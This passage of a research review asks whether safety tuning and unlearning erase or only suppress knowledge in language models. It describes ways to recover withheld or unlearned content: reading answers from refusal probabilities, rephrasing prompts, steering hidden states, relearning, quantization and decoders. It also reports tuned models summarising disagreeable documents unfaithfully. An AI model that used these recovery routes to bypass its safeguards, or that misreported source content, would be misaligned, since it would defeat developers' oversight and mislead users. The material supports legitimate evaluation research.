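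The number comparisons come closest to testing skill. A model can't have memorised every pair of numbers, so it needs some general way of comparing them. The maps from before and after tuning were about as similar for these statements as for those about cities. But the model only had to label a finished statement as true or false, which requires much less than carrying out a procedure of several steps.

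These methods suit facts better than skills. Causal tracing works best with two sentences that differ in a single word, and a probe needs one label for each hidden state. A skill such as debugging a program produces a long output in which every step depends on earlier ones. Researchers could compare function vectors before and after tuning, but a function vector selects a task and doesn't contain the ability to do it. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that their method covers only numerical answers and does not test requests to carry out a harmful task. An internal comparison for such requests would have to follow a whole procedure through both models and check whether the tuned model can still complete it.

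## Answers and refusals at successive stages of tuning

Some developers publish a copy of a model after each stage of post-training. Researchers can put the same questions to every copy to see when refusals begin and whether the remaining answers become less accurate. If tuning only suppresses knowledge, refusals should rise while accuracy holds steady, but if it overwrites knowledge, accuracy should fall as well.

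Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, made this comparison with questions about social attitudes. They asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million responses from people. The knowledge they tested is factual because it concerns what people in a country say on average.

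The researchers sorted the questions by how likely safety tuning was to make a model refuse them. They classed 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, 788 as moderate, and 47 as benign, such as a question about how important family is. Some prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, while others asked how an average citizen would respond.

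### Reading an answer from a refusal

A refusal contains no answer, but before writing its first token the model gives every possible token a probability, including the digits that would have been valid answers. Zahraei and colleagues used these probabilities to work out what the model would have answered:

1. Take the first-token probabilities for the reply in which the model refuses.
2. Keep only those for the valid options, such as 1 to 4.
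3. Divide each by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each option by its new probability and add up the products.

One question asks whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl, with answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average answer in Jordan was 3.0. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot answer", and divides the other 10% among the digits as follows.

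| Option | Probability as first token | Share among valid options | Option × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The model's withheld answer is 2.8. Its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − human average| / (highest option − lowest option)

which comes to 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93. A model that openly answered 2 would score 0.67.

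The calculation produces an answer even if the model has no relevant knowledge. Equal probabilities for the four digits would give 2.5, which scores 0.83 on this question. A good score on one question is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

When models did answer, the digit with the highest probability matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. Refusals can't be checked this way because they contain no written answer. The results also depend on how the options are presented. In one version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, reversing the order of the options changed the accuracy score for a question by 0.147 on average, and replacing the numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. Zahraei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over many questions.

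### How much better the withheld answers are

On the sensitive questions, answers that models withheld had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers they gave freely. These correspond to average errors of 0.85 and 0.93 points on a four-point scale. Zahraei and colleagues call this pattern an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed an accurate answer but safety tuning blocks it.

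The two figures are measured slightly differently, because a withheld answer can fall between two options while a freely given one is usually a whole number. If a model is equally likely to choose 2 or 3 and the human average is 2.5, its withheld answer scores 1, but a freely given 2 or 3 scores 0.83. The two averages also cover different mixtures of questions, because the models refused 42% of the time on questions about gay and transgender people but only 7% on racial and ethnic tolerance.

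A second comparison deals with both problems by calculating answers from the probabilities on both sides and comparing refusals with answers to the same question. Withheld answers were still more accurate, by 0.025. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference.

Even for the same question, refusals and answers can come from different models or concern different countries. The gap could appear without any veto if the models that know most about the region also refuse most. Results for individual models are less clear. Withheld answers were more accurate than given ones in 19 of the 23 tuned models, but that count uses the uneven comparison. Zahraei and colleagues also checked how closely each model's probabilities matched the share of people who chose each option. By that measure, withheld answers were closer to the survey in 11 of 17 models,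 but chance alone would produce at least 11 about one time in six.

The result also depends on which questions count as sensitive. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the top quarter, 222 questions, included the original 29. On this wider set the average gap was zero, although refusals still matched the full spread of human answers somewhat better. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that the veto covers only the few topics that safety tuning targets. That is plausible, but the original effect was small and disappeared in the larger sample, so it may also have been partly luck.

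Answers mislabelled as refusals don't seem to explain the gap. Human reviewers found that 136 of 500 responses labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. The gap grew to 0.030 when the researchers excluded such cases.

It is less certain what the models are withholding. The researchers tested whether withheld answers matched opinion in the country named in the prompt better than opinion in other countries, and found only a weak tendency. Much of the withheld knowledge may be a general impression of opinion in the region, with little specific to Jordan or Libya.

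### Refusals and accuracy from stage to stage

Zahraei and colleagues tested the base model of OLMo 3 32B and all three later stages. The table gives the results on sensitive questions when the model had to answer as a citizen of the country.

| Stage | Share refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 0.186 | 0.670 |
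| Reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

Between fine-tuning and the final model, refusals nearly quadrupled, while the accuracy of the remaining answers rose and then levelled off. If tuning had damaged the model's knowledge of the whole subject, that accuracy should have fallen.

The accuracy column does not cover the questions that the model refused. The researchers ran a partial check on the smaller OLMo 3 7B, using only questions that all four versions answered. Accuracy rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training, so the gain did not come only from the model no longer answering hard questions. This check also leaves out the refused questions. A more direct test would compare the final model's withheld answers with the base model's answers to the same questions.

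The base model's refusal rate of 0.205 is also a problem for the simple account, because nobody had trained that model to refuse. A base model often continues a prompt without answering it, and the refusal count probably includes such replies. Some of the later refusals may also be unrelated to safety. Across the 17 fully tuned models, the refusal rate was 23.9% on sensitive questions and 12.4% on benign ones, so only about half of the rate on sensitive questions is specific to their subjects. In OLMo 3 32B, the largest increase in refusals came in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and is not mainly safety tuning.

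Tuning need not lead to more refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, and it answered the sensitive questions more accurately than any other model in the study.

### Getting a model to state what it withheld

If the model still has the knowledge, rephrasing the question may bring it out. The refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6% when the prompt asked how an average citizen would respond instead of telling the model to be one. On the question about university, a version of OLMo 3 7B refused to answer as a Jordanian but gave the correct answer, 3, when asked about an average Jordanian. The paper lists 15 cases like this, with answers all very close to the survey average. These cases were selected, so they show that suppression happens but not how often.

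The two prompts also differ in that one requires the model to voice an opinion and the other to report what people think. A model may refuse the first because it involves playing a part, yet still state the fact in response to the second.

Changing the hidden states could also switch refusals on and off. Adding or subtracting a refusal direction moved the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B between 0% and 100% on 20 prompts. The researchers also took questions that Tulu 3 8B answered for one country and refused for another. Copying hidden states from the answered prompt into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 cases, while copying in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7. But the copied states may have carried over the first country's answer, so the new replies aren't good evidence that the model knew about the second country.

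Suppression explains only some of the failures. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the failures on 11 of the 29 sensitive questions to it, because models often refused those questions but were fairly accurate when they answered. Models readily answered another nine questions, most of which were about gender equality, but their answers were inaccurate. The knowledge needed for those nine may be absent or overwritten, and the study's results can't show which.

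There is also weak evidence that tuning damages stored knowledge. In seven tuned models, probes could recover some of the differences between countries from early layers but not from the last few. The researchers did not probe any base models, so this may have been true before tuning too. They conclude that tuning probably suppresses answers and partly counteracts the stored knowledge, with suppression having the larger effect on sensitive questions.

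### Training with and without safety data

Each stage of post-training mixes safety examples with many others, so a change between stages may have little to do with safety. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B twice, using the published training data and code of Tulu 3. Both runs included supervised fine-tuning and preference training. One used all the data, and the other left out the examples that a classifier had labelled as safety-related.

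Their main test was whether a model accurately summarises a document it disagrees with. Suppose a document says that a large study found smoking to be harmless. A faithful summary reports that claim, though it may add a separate disclaimer. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the central claim agrees with what models believe, and had another model judge the summaries. They then calculated

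faithfulness gap = % faithful when the model agrees − % faithful when it disagrees

The released version of Tulu 3 8B, after preference training, faithfully summarised 96.2% of the documents it agreed with but only 70.1% of the others, a gap of 26.1 points. The next table shows the models the researchers trained themselves. The safety and capability scores are averages over standard tests, and the gaps are in percentage points.

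| Training | Safety score | Capability score | Gap on safety topics | Gap on facts and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 88.2 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 49.6 | 59.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Preference training, all data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| Preference training, no safety data | 48.4 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary cause of unfaithful summaries on safety topics, but the table supports a weaker claim. Removing the data narrowed the gap after preference training from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so more than 80% of it remained. Even without safety data, preference training more than doubled the gap, from 14.9 to 32.9 points. The remaining gap may exist because the classifier missed some safety examples, or because a general preference for correct replies teaches models to correct what they read.

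These summaries show how tuning can keep a model from expressing information without making it refuse, though they don't test stored knowledge, because the claim is in the prompt. On safety topics, the released Tulu 3 70B reported the opposite of the document's claim in 6.2% of cases before preference training and in 46.9% after. It could still summarise, since it was faithful to 96.7% of the documents it agreed with. For some models, a plain instruction to report the source faithfully removed most of the problem. It raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to documents it disagreed with from 78.6% to 96.1%, but made the final Tulu 3 8B slightly worse.

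The capability scores are more direct evidence about overwriting, and they show no sign that safety tuning lowered overall ability. The models trained without safety examples scored lower, by 7.9 points after fine-tuning and 5.2 after preference training. They should have scored higher if safety examples damaged what the model had learned. This doesn't prove that safety data improves a model, because the filtered training set was smaller and the classifier may have removed generally useful examples. Removing the same number of random examples would provide a fair comparison.

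### Accuracy lost on reasoning

Other experiments have found large losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. More recent studies concentrate on models trained to reason at length. *SAVeR²* (2026) expresses the change in their performance as

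Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the score on reasoning tests, θ₀ stands for the weights before safety tuning and θ for the weights after it. If Δ is negative, the loss is called the *safety tax*.

The term comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Alibaba's Qwen 32B assistant, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. They did this with two kinds of reply. The *direct refusals* all had the same short reasoning before the refusal, while the *reasoned refusals* had long reasoning written for each question. All figures in the table are percentages.

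| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH500 consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Tuning on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points. Tuning on reasoned refusals lowered the score by 7.1 points but only halved the harmful answers. The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME is a difference of three problems, because the test has just 30. After tuning on direct refusals, the model failed 214 of the 458 MATH500 problems it had solved before, far too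 many to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning are hard to combine when developers train for one after the other. Their results for two other reasoning models suggest that the training text also matters. Training LIMO-32B on refusals that included reasoning lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on the same examples lost only one point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in those examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text similar to a model's own does less damage.

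The experiment has no control for the form of the examples. Researchers could fine-tune the same model on 1,000 harmless questions, giving each the same fixed line of reasoning and a short reply. If the model's mathematical performance fell as much, the cause would be the short, repetitive text rather than the refusals. Short reasoning alone may not explain the decline, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy.

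Developers also don't usually train on refusals alone. Tulu 3 mixes safety examples with many others. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage that worked on harmlessness and reasoning together. This difference may explain why safety data accompanied higher capability in the Tulu 3 experiment, while training on refusals alone accompanied much lower accuracy. The survey on trustworthiness defines the safety tax as "inevitably" occurring, but the Tulu 3 result is evidence against that.

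### A lost skill or a lost habit

A model that scores lower on mathematics may still have the skill. After five rounds of tuning on examples with almost no reasoning, it may have stopped working problems out. The skill would then be suppressed, and this could happen without the model refusing any question on the mathematics test.

After tuning on direct refusals, s1.1-32B did worse than Qwen, the model it was built from, on all three tests, scoring 48.8% against 65.2% on MATH500. This could be a sign of real damage, since a model that had only lost the habit of long reasoning might be expected to do about as well as Qwen. But an ordinary assistant also writes out some working before answering, and if tuning removed that too, the score could fall below Qwen's with the skill intact.

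Factual answers can suffer in the same way. Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f". The original model reasoned for hundreds of words, rejecting several candidates, before it found the right one. After training on reasoned refusals, the model still tried to answer but got it wrong. It may have stored the fact as well as before but searched for it less thoroughly, though one example can't establish that.

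Some losses of this kind are *spurious forgetting*, in which a score falls after new training but recovers after brief training on unrelated material. The unrelated material can't have taught the lost skill, so the skill must have survived. To test this on s1.1-32B, researchers could briefly train the version tuned on direct refusals on long, careful answers about history or cooking that contain no mathematics. If its MATH500 score returned to about 90%, tuning would have changed only how the model approaches a problem. If the score stayed near 50%, damage to the skill would be more likely, although a different kind of training might still restore it. This test works like a relearning test but has less risk of teaching the answers again.

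Developers of the most capable models could provide better evidence by training two variants that differ only in refusal training and publishing both variants' scores on the same tests. The score of the variant without refusal training helps readers judge what a model could do if misused, but they need both scores to tell whether refusal training destroyed any knowledge or skills.

Developers also often use external filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Switching a filter off can greatly increase the number of harmful answers, but it does not change the model's weights, so the increase is not evidence of how safety tuning affected the model's knowledge.

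## Attempts to remove knowledge after training

*Unlearning* aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. In refusal training, which aims to change how a model responds, any loss of knowledge is a side effect. Developers consider unlearning when a model has learned something it should not have, such as private details or methods of attack, and training a new model without that material would cost too much. The results also bear on safety tuning, because if methods designed to destroy knowledge mostly hide it, refusal training is unlikely to have destroyed much by accident.

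Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success strictly. Take a fact that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine training and unlearning one model in a world where the answer is 1948 and another in a world where it is 1949. If the mutual information is zero, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. A model that has only learned to withhold the year does not meet this standard, because the year still affects its weights.

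### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods start from a *forget set* of text about the unwanted material and a *retain set* of text on which the model should perform as before. They differ in how they use the forget set.

The simplest methods raise the loss. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and *gradient ascent* runs the same procedure backwards. Because the loss can rise without limit, this soon ruins the model, so *gradient difference* adds a counterweight:

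total = −(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set)

Training lowers this total, and the constant α sets how much the retain set counts. If α is 1 and both losses are 2, the total is 0. A change that raises the forget loss to 5 and the retain loss to 2.5 lowers the total to −2.5. A change that damages some other knowledge can therefore still lower the total if it has a large enough effect on the forget set.

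Preference-style methods adapt the preference training that developers use to make models less abusive. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) has rejected answers but no preferred ones. If N is the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it, the method lowers

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log N)

With β at 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when N is 1. It falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and it never goes below zero. The updates to the weights therefore shrink once the answer has become unlikely, which makes the method gentler than gradient ascent.

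A third family of methods scrambles hidden states. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random direction at chosen layers, and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. Later layers then receive noise when the unwanted topic comes up.

A model can also seem to forget without any change to its weights. *UNBIND* (2026) describes a method that alters hidden states while the model runs, and only when the text requires it. The method cut two models' reproduction of chosen code by 97–99%. The weights still contain all the knowledge, so a test of outputs alone can't show that unlearning has removed anything.

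### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In early relearning tests, researchers retrained a model on the material it was supposed to have forgotten. The results were hard to interpret because retraining on a fact also teaches it. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, researchers still have to judge whether that is fast enough to suggest the model had kept the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, a model can't infer the year Pac-Man came out from the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

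Suppose a model knows the years of 785 events, and unlearning makes it fail on all of them. A researcher retrains it on 628 of the events, then asks it multiple-choice questions with four options about the other 157. The results in the table are invented.

| Correct answers out of 157 | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on the other 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge suppressed | 126 | 45 | 120 |
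| Knowledge removed | 126 | 45 | 41 |

A model that knows none of the 157 years will get about 39 right by guessing, and will rarely get more than 50. Retraining on the other 628 events can't teach it these years, because those events contain no information about them. If it gets 120 right after retraining, the years must already have been in the weights, and retraining has only undone a general tendency not to give them.

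Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of questions about things the model had learned in pretraining. One covered the years of twentieth-century events, another came from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, and the third came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They measured

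recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies taken on the untaught questions after the same retraining. As long as unlearning had not done much harm to the model's other abilities, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and all three sets.

The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives 45 out of 55, or about 82%, so most of the knowledge had still clearly survived. On the event years, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

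### Facts that did disappear

A fourth set paired random names with random birth years, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate just under 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

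The first version of the study also reported recovery here, but some names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked a question. When they removed the duplicates, most of the recovery after the two methods disappeared.

The corrected result shows that the test can come out negative. It also suggests, from a single dataset, that facts learned in brief fine-tuning are easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, uses invented authors that models learn about through fine-tuning, so success on it may exaggerate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that safety tuning has to deal with.

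To check that the test detects hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the weights that had learned the birthdays could not change. Accuracy on the birthdays chosen for unlearning fell to 35%, while accuracy on others stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

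A failure to recover facts is still weaker evidence than a success, because if a method hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some would not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger accept this, and also that the test can't cover skills. For example, nobody can divide the ability to program into independent parts, train a model on some and be sure of not having taught the rest. They therefore removed WMDP questions that required a skill, such as working out which input makes a piece of code return a given value. Some MMLU questions require calculation, so that set is less purely factual than the others.

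### Matching a model that never learned the skill

For skills, researchers need another baseline, and the obvious one is a model that never had the skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They ran the experiment once with Korean as the unwanted skill and English as the wanted one, and once with multiplication and division as unwanted and addition and subtraction as wanted. It had five steps:

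1. Train a *reference model* on both the wanted and the unwanted material.
2. Train an *oracle*, a model of the same design, without the unwanted material.
3. Train the reference model to give every token the same probability as the oracle does, on text of both kinds.
4. Train a fresh network with random weights to match the oracle in the same way.
5. Train all three (the altered reference model, the fresh network and the oracle) on the unwanted material, and compare how fast they learn it.

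After steps 3 and 4, both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle. This is a closer match than most unlearning methods can achieve, since they only approximate the behaviour of a model that never saw the forget set. Yet the altered reference model learned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle in both experiments and at every training speed the researchers tried. The fresh network learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

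The two students had learned from the same outputs but differed in their starting weights. One began with weights that had once supported Korean or multiplication, and training it to match the oracle evidently left much of that structure in place.

### How identical behaviour can hide different knowledge

An invented network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input x by both weights, so its output is *a* · *b* · x. The skill is to multiply by 10. Models A and B both have *b* set to 0, but *a* is 10 in model A and 0.1 in model B. They each output 0 for every input, so no one could distinguish them by their outputs alone.

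Now train both on one example, in which the input is 1 and the right output is 10. Training changes *b* in proportion to the error multiplied by *a*. With a step size of 0.01,

new *b* = 0 + 0.01 · *a* · (10 − 0)

In model A, *b* becomes 1 and the output becomes 10, which is correct. In model B, *b* becomes 0.01 and the output becomes 0.001. One step restored the skill in model A because its useful weight was still there and only the connection to the output had been lost.

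*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the last step of a language model, which gives each token a score. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "2004" has a score of 3 and "2005" a score of 1, the probability is split 88% to 12% between them, and adding 2 to both scores doesn't change that split. A direction in the hidden states that raises all scores equally therefore has no effect on the output probabilities, whatever it encodes.

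Their theorem puts a limit on each side. Let S be the sensitive answer, R the hidden state and Z the next token, given the text so far, C. Then

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average position along the direction for each possible answer, Var(μ) and N(μ) are two measures of how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise around them. The quantity ε measures how unequally the direction affects the scores. If ε is zero, the next token carries no information about the answer, while the hidden state can carry any amount. The theorem shows only that such hiding is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether real unlearning methods do it.

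Lee and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that they could, but the language models had only 100 million weights, and half of their training text was Korean, a far larger share than any dangerous subject has in ordinary pretraining. Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the whole skill survived. A network that had lost Korean grammar but still represented Korean words well would relearn the language faster than one that had never been trained on it.

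### Recovery without any teaching

Some experiments restore unlearned knowledge through changes that can't have taught it to the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that unlearned content can return when developers store the weights less precisely, as they often do to save memory. It suggests that unlearning barely moves the weights, because larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. If unlearning shifts a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, both values round to 0.5, so rounding to the nearest tenth erases the change. Rounding adds no facts, so when content returns this way, it is strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

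*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether image classifiers could recover unlearned knowledge without being retrained on it, and compared them with a classifier that had never learned it. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, and further training on other pictures alone raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the other pictures could not have taught the answers. However, picture labels are very different from facts and skills in a language model.

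### Reading forgotten content from hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for knowledge that remained in language models after unlearning, without retraining the models. They attached a decoder to each layer to turn its hidden state into token probabilities, as the model's own last step does, but trained the decoder to produce the answers the model was meant to forget. They trained on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested on the other 20%. The tests covered news articles, TOFU's invented authors and WMDP's biology questions, so they mostly concern facts.

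For most unlearning methods, decoders on some of the layers recovered more of the forgotten content than appeared in the model's own output. The decoders also changed the ranking of methods. On the original multiple-choice version of the biology test, RMU seemed to have removed more than NPO, because the RMU model scored 31.2% and the NPO model 42.5%. But when decoders generated free-form answers from the hidden states, they recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

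The study does not report results for the same decoders on a model that had never learned the material, so it is hard to tell how much of the content came from the hidden states. For the 7-billion-weight model, a decoder has about 131 million coefficients, enough to learn a good deal from its own training questions. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions about each author, so unless the split between training and test questions kept authors apart, the decoder was trained on other answers about the same people.

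A further difficulty is that a model may be able to infer an answer without having read the text it comes from. One of the paper's examples is a question, based on a news article, about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave wrong years, but decoders at a late layer gave the right one, 2005. A model could infer that year from the couple's civil partnership in December 2005.

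*Suppression is not Deletion* tests unlearning in code models that learned to call functions a software library has since withdrawn. This knowledge is partly factual (which calls belong to the old version) and partly a habit of writing code. After each of four unlearning methods, linear probes could distinguish outdated calls from current ones as well as they could in the base model. A little further training also made the models write the outdated calls again, in two model families and with two libraries.

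The probe result alone would be weak evidence, because two calls with different names produce different hidden states in any model, so a probe could learn to tell the names apart. The return of the behaviour is better evidence, provided the retraining examples did not teach the old calls.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about networks that sort inputs into classes. Many unlearning methods left the features in the last layer intact and only broke the match between them and the final classification step. A new linear probe trained on those features came close to the original accuracy.

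### When sentence form drives recovery

Relearning scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to how much knowledge survived. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining on text about the same topic lost most of its advantage in bringing back forgotten facts when every set of text got the same number of training steps. An earlier benchmark had concluded that same-topic text works best, but it had given some sets more steps than others. For Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler raised the score about as much as text about Harry Potter.

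That score measured how many words an answer shared, in the same order, with the original model's answer. It can rise because the model has returned to its old phrasing, even if the content is wrong.

In their main experiment, on TOFU, the researchers used a stricter measure. They made a model forget ten authors and then asked for each author's full name, given the place and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name. They compared two kinds of retraining text:

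- *Same topic*: other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- *Same form*: questions that ask for a full name in the same way, but about authors the model had not been told to forget.

Text with the same form restored far more names than text on the same topic under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, text with the same form restored some names within a few steps, while text on the same topic restored none, although it mentioned the authors' names.

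The cause seems to lie in what unlearning suppressed. Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name itself), and calculated

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

The ratio rose during unlearning, which means the methods suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. Retraining on the same phrase with other names removed this suppression.

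The retraining text with the same form did not contain the forgotten names, so the names must have come from the weights. The finding mainly shows that relearning tests can miss knowledge that is still there. A researcher who had tried only text on the same topic would have concluded that the names were gone. Deeb and Roger's test is less prone to this error because its retraining and test questions share a format.

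Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that teach the model to refuse questions about the forget set. In these tests, which used invented facts, retraining on text with the same form undid the safety training far more easily than the unlearning.

### What a recovered score can hide

A small rise in the probability of the right letter can be enough to restore a multiple-choice score, even if the model still can't use the knowledge. In small samples from unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, fewer than half of the correct biology answers recovered by changing the hidden states had an explanation that supported them. Others had explanations that contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. Among answers that had been right throughout, only about 60% had a supporting explanation, so part of the problem was general damage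 from unlearning.

If unlearning has made a model incoherent, almost any further training may repair it and raise all its scores, including the one on the forgotten topic. This general improvement can be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Researchers can check for it by testing unrelated subjects before and after the training. Only the part of the topic's gain that exceeds the gains on those subjects counts as recovered knowledge.

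Unlearning does destroy some things, though not always the intended ones. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* found losses of harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks had missed, both close to the forgotten topic and further from it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compared eight methods for unlearning outdated library calls and found that the more aggressive ones also removed code that developers wanted to keep. In both cases, the missing knowledge may have been suppressed rather than erased, and only a recovery test could show which.

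*RESTOR* (2025) tested whether unlearning false facts brings back the true ones. It trained models on false statements about 50 entities and then applied unlearning to those statements. If the false statements had only hidden the original facts, removing them might have brought the originals back. Common methods such as gradient ascent removed the false facts well but were poor at restoring the true ones. Either the false training had overwritten the originals, or unlearning had suppressed everything about those entities.

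### Methods that claim deeper removal

Several groups have used these findings to design methods that should resist recovery. Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning, so that the method could not succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining with the original sentence form no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to retain. But the names were facts from fine-tuning, which are easier to erase, and training on varied questions may have suppressed the names in more contexts rather than erasing them.

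Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against its own decoders to make the forgotten answers hard to read from its hidden states. On the news articles, the model scored 26.8 for verbatim recall after relearning, compared with 41.3 for a rival method built to resist relearning. That is a reduction of 35%, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%. On TOFU, the model scored 20.4 after relearning, the same as with plain NPO. The method therefore reduces recovery on some tests but does not eliminate it.

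Siddiqui and colleagues found that removed knowledge was harder to relearn when unlearning had moved the weights further from their original values, and they designed methods that force the weights further away. This agrees with the result on rounding, where small changes to the weights were easy to undo.

Lee and colleagues go furthest in changing the weights. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network on the resulting model's outputs. The new network learns the wanted behaviour but has none of the old weights, where the unwanted skill could survive. In some cases it learned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. This is the best evidence that researchers can remove a skill and not just block it, although the new network never had the skill in the first place.

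Their cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random number

With α at 0.6, for example, the network keeps 40% of each old weight and adds some noise. Training on the undamaged version's outputs then repairs the wanted abilities. Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-weight model, the advantage was less clear. The model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect they used too little text for the repair.

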